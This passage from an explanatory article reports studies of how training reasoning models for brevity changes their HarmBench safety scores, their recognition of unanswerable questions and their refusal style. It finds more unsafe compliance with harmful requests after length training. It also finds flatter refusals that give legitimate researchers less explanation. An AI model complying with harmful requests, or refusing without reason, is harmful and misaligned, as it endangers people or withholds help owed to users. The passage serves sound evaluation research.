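The smaller model changed differently. Its safety score barely moved, but it had little room to fall because the model already responded unsafely to almost four fifths of the harmful requests. Its score for recognizing unanswerable questions fell by up to 16 points. With L1-Exact, the average response to these questions shrank from 1,125 tokens to 395, so the model may have stopped before establishing that the passage lacked the answer. But Qwen3-8B also wrote 29% less on these questions with L1-Exact, and its score rose. On DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, L1-Exact lowered scores by only 1.5 points on HarmBench and 3.8 on FaithEval.

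Zeng and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Training for brevity may overwrite some of what the model learned in safety training, or a shorter chain of thought may leave less room to consider whether a request is harmful. Their figures suggest that the second cause is not a full explanation. TokenSkip, a method that drops less important tokens from the reasoning, cut Qwen3-8B's HarmBench responses to 500 tokens, and 65.3% of them were safe. With L1-Max, responses averaged 505 tokens and 58.0% were safe. Telling the original model to be concise lowered the safe share to 63.0%, even though its responses grew from 682 tokens to 880.

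The study has no control model that received L1's mathematics training without the length reward, so the mathematics training itself may have caused some or all of the safety loss.

### Putting safety and length in one score

To compare methods across different starting models, Zeng and colleagues combine each benchmark score with the saving in length:

$$E = \left(\frac{\text{score after}}{\text{score before}}\right)^{2} \left(\frac{\text{length before}}{\text{length after}}\right)^{0.5}$$

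The exponents give the score more weight than the length. A value above 1 counts as a net gain, and a value below 1 counts as a net loss. The calculation for L1-Exact on Qwen3-8B is as follows.

- **Safety:** (58.8/68.8)² × (682/553)<sup>0.5</sup> = 0.730 × 1.111 = 0.81
- **Multilingual accuracy:** (68.2/65.9)² × (1,394/828)<sup>0.5</sup> = 1.071 × 1.298 = 1.39

The average of these two values is 1.10, which would make the method look like an improvement overall, so Zeng and colleagues report a separate score for each benchmark. They also tried nine combinations of exponents, and in nearly all of them L1 lost on safety and gained elsewhere. However, the 1.39 reflects the change in length more than the change in accuracy, since it would still have been 1.30 if accuracy had not changed.

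Separate scores can also hide a safety loss. A version of QwQ-32B-Preview shortened with O1-Pruner fell from 64.2% safe responses to 54.2%, the same 10-point drop as L1-Exact. Its HarmBench responses were about half as long, so its efficiency score was 1.02, a slight net gain. But few developers would accept 40 more unsafe responses to 400 harmful requests in exchange for shorter text.

Length is awkward to reward on a safety test because refusals are usually short and harmful answers are often long. Average length therefore depends partly on how often the model refuses. The percentages before and after training are easier to interpret.

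### A preference-trained counterexample

Zeng and colleagues also tried to shorten models' answers without these losses. They used DPO on pairs from two public collections of rated responses, keeping only those in which the higher-rated response was also shorter. Unlike training on the shortest correct solutions to mathematics problems, this method covers other kinds of request and rewards quality as well as brevity.

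Qwen3-8B trained this way wrote 19.3% less on GSM8K and MATH500 and was slightly more accurate on both. Its share of safe responses on HarmBench fell by 3.8 points, which could be chance, and the other three scores stayed within a point of the original model's. The share of safe responses rose from 30.5% to 34.8% for DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model and from 71.5% to 82.2% for a newer DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters.

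These results show that a model can be trained to give shorter answers without becoming less safe, but the comparison with L1 is uneven. On HarmBench, the DPO version of Qwen3-8B wrote only 5% less than the original, while L1-Exact wrote 19% less. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the DPO version wrote 4% to 7% more and solved one fewer problem on each. The starting model also scored only 63.0% on MATH500, far below the 93.6% that the Amazon team measured for Qwen3-8B, so the test settings probably lowered both versions' scores. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the choice of pairs or the DPO objective protected the other scores.

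### Terser refusals and ordinary chat

A model can also refuse as often as before but in a different way. The two researchers gave their models 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception, then used a judge model to sort the responses into four groups: full compliance, compliance with caveats, soft refusals that explain the reason, and hard refusals that are brief and flat.

At α = 0.4, hard refusals were more common than in the matching models trained without a penalty, by roughly 5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 8 for DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model and 3 for Nemotron. Soft refusals were less common. The two compliance groups changed only slightly, and the direction varied by model.

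The penalty therefore affected the wording of refusals more than their number. Someone researching fraud for a legitimate reason learns less from a flat refusal than from one that explains the problem or offers a safer way to help. This difference is lost when responses are labelled only as safe or unsafe.

These results look milder than L1's 10-point loss on HarmBench, but the two experiments used different models, kinds of request and rewards. Only L1-Exact's reward penalizes wrong answers for their length. No one has compared the two rewards on the same model and harmful requests.

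The two researchers also used the judge model to check answers in ordinary conversation for confident false statements, confused or contradictory reasoning, and hostile or crude language. The answers were to the same 100 user requests they had checked for missing information. The judge model flagged these problems about as often in the penalized model's answers as in the control's.

A sample of 100 can only rule out large changes. If confident false statements had risen from 2 responses to 5, the difference would have been indistinguishable from chance. The judge also read only the visible answers, so the comparison can't show whether the reasoning behind them changed.
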